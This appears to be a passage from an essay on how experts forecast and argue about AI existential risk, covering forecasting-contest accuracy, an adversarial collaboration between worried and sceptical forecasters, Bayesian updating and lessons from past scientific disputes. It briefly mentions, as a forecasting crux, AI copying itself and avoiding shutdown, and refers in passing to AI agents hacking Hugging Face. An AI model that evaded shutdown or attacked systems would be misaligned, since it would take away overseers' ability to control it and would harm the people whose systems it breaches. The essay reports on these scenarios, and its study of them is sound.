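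In a 2022 forecasting contest, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, but the superforecasters' estimates were closer. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

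The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried about human extinction and found no clear relationship. A good record on the questions answered so far is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about the danger.

This is less odd than it sounds, because the size of the danger depends on two separate probabilities:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

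The forecasts Todd scored mostly concern the first probability. Someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still be badly wrong about the second.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design research together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were specialists, but only two of the sceptics were, and the other nine were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background papers, argued online and by video, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

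| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly changed their views, and many participants said the discussions had not caused the changes they did make. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

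By powerful AI, the institute meant AI that outperforms people at mental tasks in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Both groups thought this was very likely by 2100, so their disagreement was almost entirely about what would follow. Dividing each group's final risk by its probability of powerful AI gives the approximate chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

Worried group: 0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23 per cent

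Sceptics: 0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13 per cent

Even if the sceptics had been certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent. However, they expected AI to take much longer to surpass people in every respect than the worried group did, so faster progress could still affect their view of the danger. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

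Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected a crux of this quality to close only about 1.2 points of a typical 22.7-point gap. Another informative question was whether a participant's own colleagues would change their minds. Relying on colleagues is sensible for someone who cannot check everything, but it could stop a whole group from changing its mind while each member waits for the others.

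Shared evidence can even widen the gap. Suppose a test result is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a worried person who puts the probability of danger at 20 per cent should move to 50 per cent, and a sceptic at 0.12 per cent should move to about 0.5 per cent. Both have responded correctly, but they are now almost 50 points apart instead of 20. After four independent results of this kind, the sceptic would reach about 24 per cent. A sceptic whose estimate moves only slightly is therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

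The project is weaker evidence about a dispute between AI researchers than its title suggests, because most of the sceptics came from outside the field. It also took place three years before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, so a new round might produce larger changes of view.

Other attempts have had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 contest had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side "materially moved the other's views". The problem is not limited to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had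 changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Agreeing on what to do

An adversarial collaboration can be useful even if nobody changes sides. In July 2025 three workshop participants, including writers from both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. That November the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that current AI should not control critical systems. They also wanted independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers and government monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion, though they still disagreed about how likely such an explosion was.

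Rivals can agree on a prediction and be wrong. The essay also predicted that AI would still not be able to discover new science on its own in early 2029. Both sides were too cautious, at least about mathematics. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in the field by October 2026, less than a year after the essay appeared.

### Practical lessons

The older disputes suggest other steps AI researchers could take, the simplest of which is to correct errors openly. The UCS lost an argument about satellites but gave its readers better numbers, whereas Sagan's group let an outdated estimate of cooling stay in circulation. *AI 2027* offers a good example, because its writers disclosed in the joint essay that their median dates for AI that matches top human experts had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. An opponent can quote such a correction as proof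 of unreliability, but people who never publish one are harder to trust.

Researchers could also report ranges. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why. One side has a star, two do not, and the other three are hidden, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Someone who assumes that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or not would say 42 per cent, which looks as precise as a figure from a fully examined die. The range shows how much is unknown, and it narrows if another side is uncovered.

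Ranges have a weakness too, as the dispute over nuclear winter showed, because each side can quote only the end that supports its case. A panel can help by also explaining what evidence would narrow the range and printing the reasons of members who disagree. Nierenberg's committee did something similar in 1983 by having specialists sign their own chapters, which later allowed historians to compare the chapters with the summary.

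Funding is easier to disclose. The Forecasting Research Institute named Open Philanthropy as its funder and said that the funder's staff had helped to suggest participants who were worried about AI, so readers can allow for this when judging the result. Happer, by contrast, advised people posing as clients to send money through a charity that would hide its source.

Disclosure does not replace evidence, however. Stuiver could find the founders' mistake with carbon-14 because other scientists had access to the measurements. Cotra argues it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" AI safety when companies do not make standard, falsifiable claims. Evaluators with company badges and laptops would help outsiders most if the companies let them publish their findings.

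### Calling people merchants of doubt

Some writers already treat the question of AI risk as settled. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, uses the label "deniers", which is familiar from the climate dispute. The label made sense there once decades of measurements had ruled out the main alternative explanations for warming. AI specialists have not reached that point, so calling sceptics deniers implies that an open question has only one respectable answer. It can also lead readers to ignore a sceptic such as LeCun, who may be following the evidence.

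It is fairer to base the charge on evidence of what a particular person did. The tobacco companies hid what their research was for, and the Marshall Institute's founders printed only part of Hansen's graph. Critics could show both without guessing at anyone's motives. A scientist who argues openly, discloses funding and says what would change his or her mind has done nothing comparable, even if the argument turns out to be wrong. Some dissent is also correct, as it would have been to say in 1990 that the IPCC's forecast of 0.3 °C of warming per decade was too high.

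A serious reply to this objection is that waiting until all AI researchers agree may mean waiting too long, as Suomi warned about the climate in 1979. But governments can take precautions while a question is still open, and people can support those precautions without calling the other side deniers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast in *AI 2027*, yet they and the forecast's writers signed the same call for audits and whistleblower protections.
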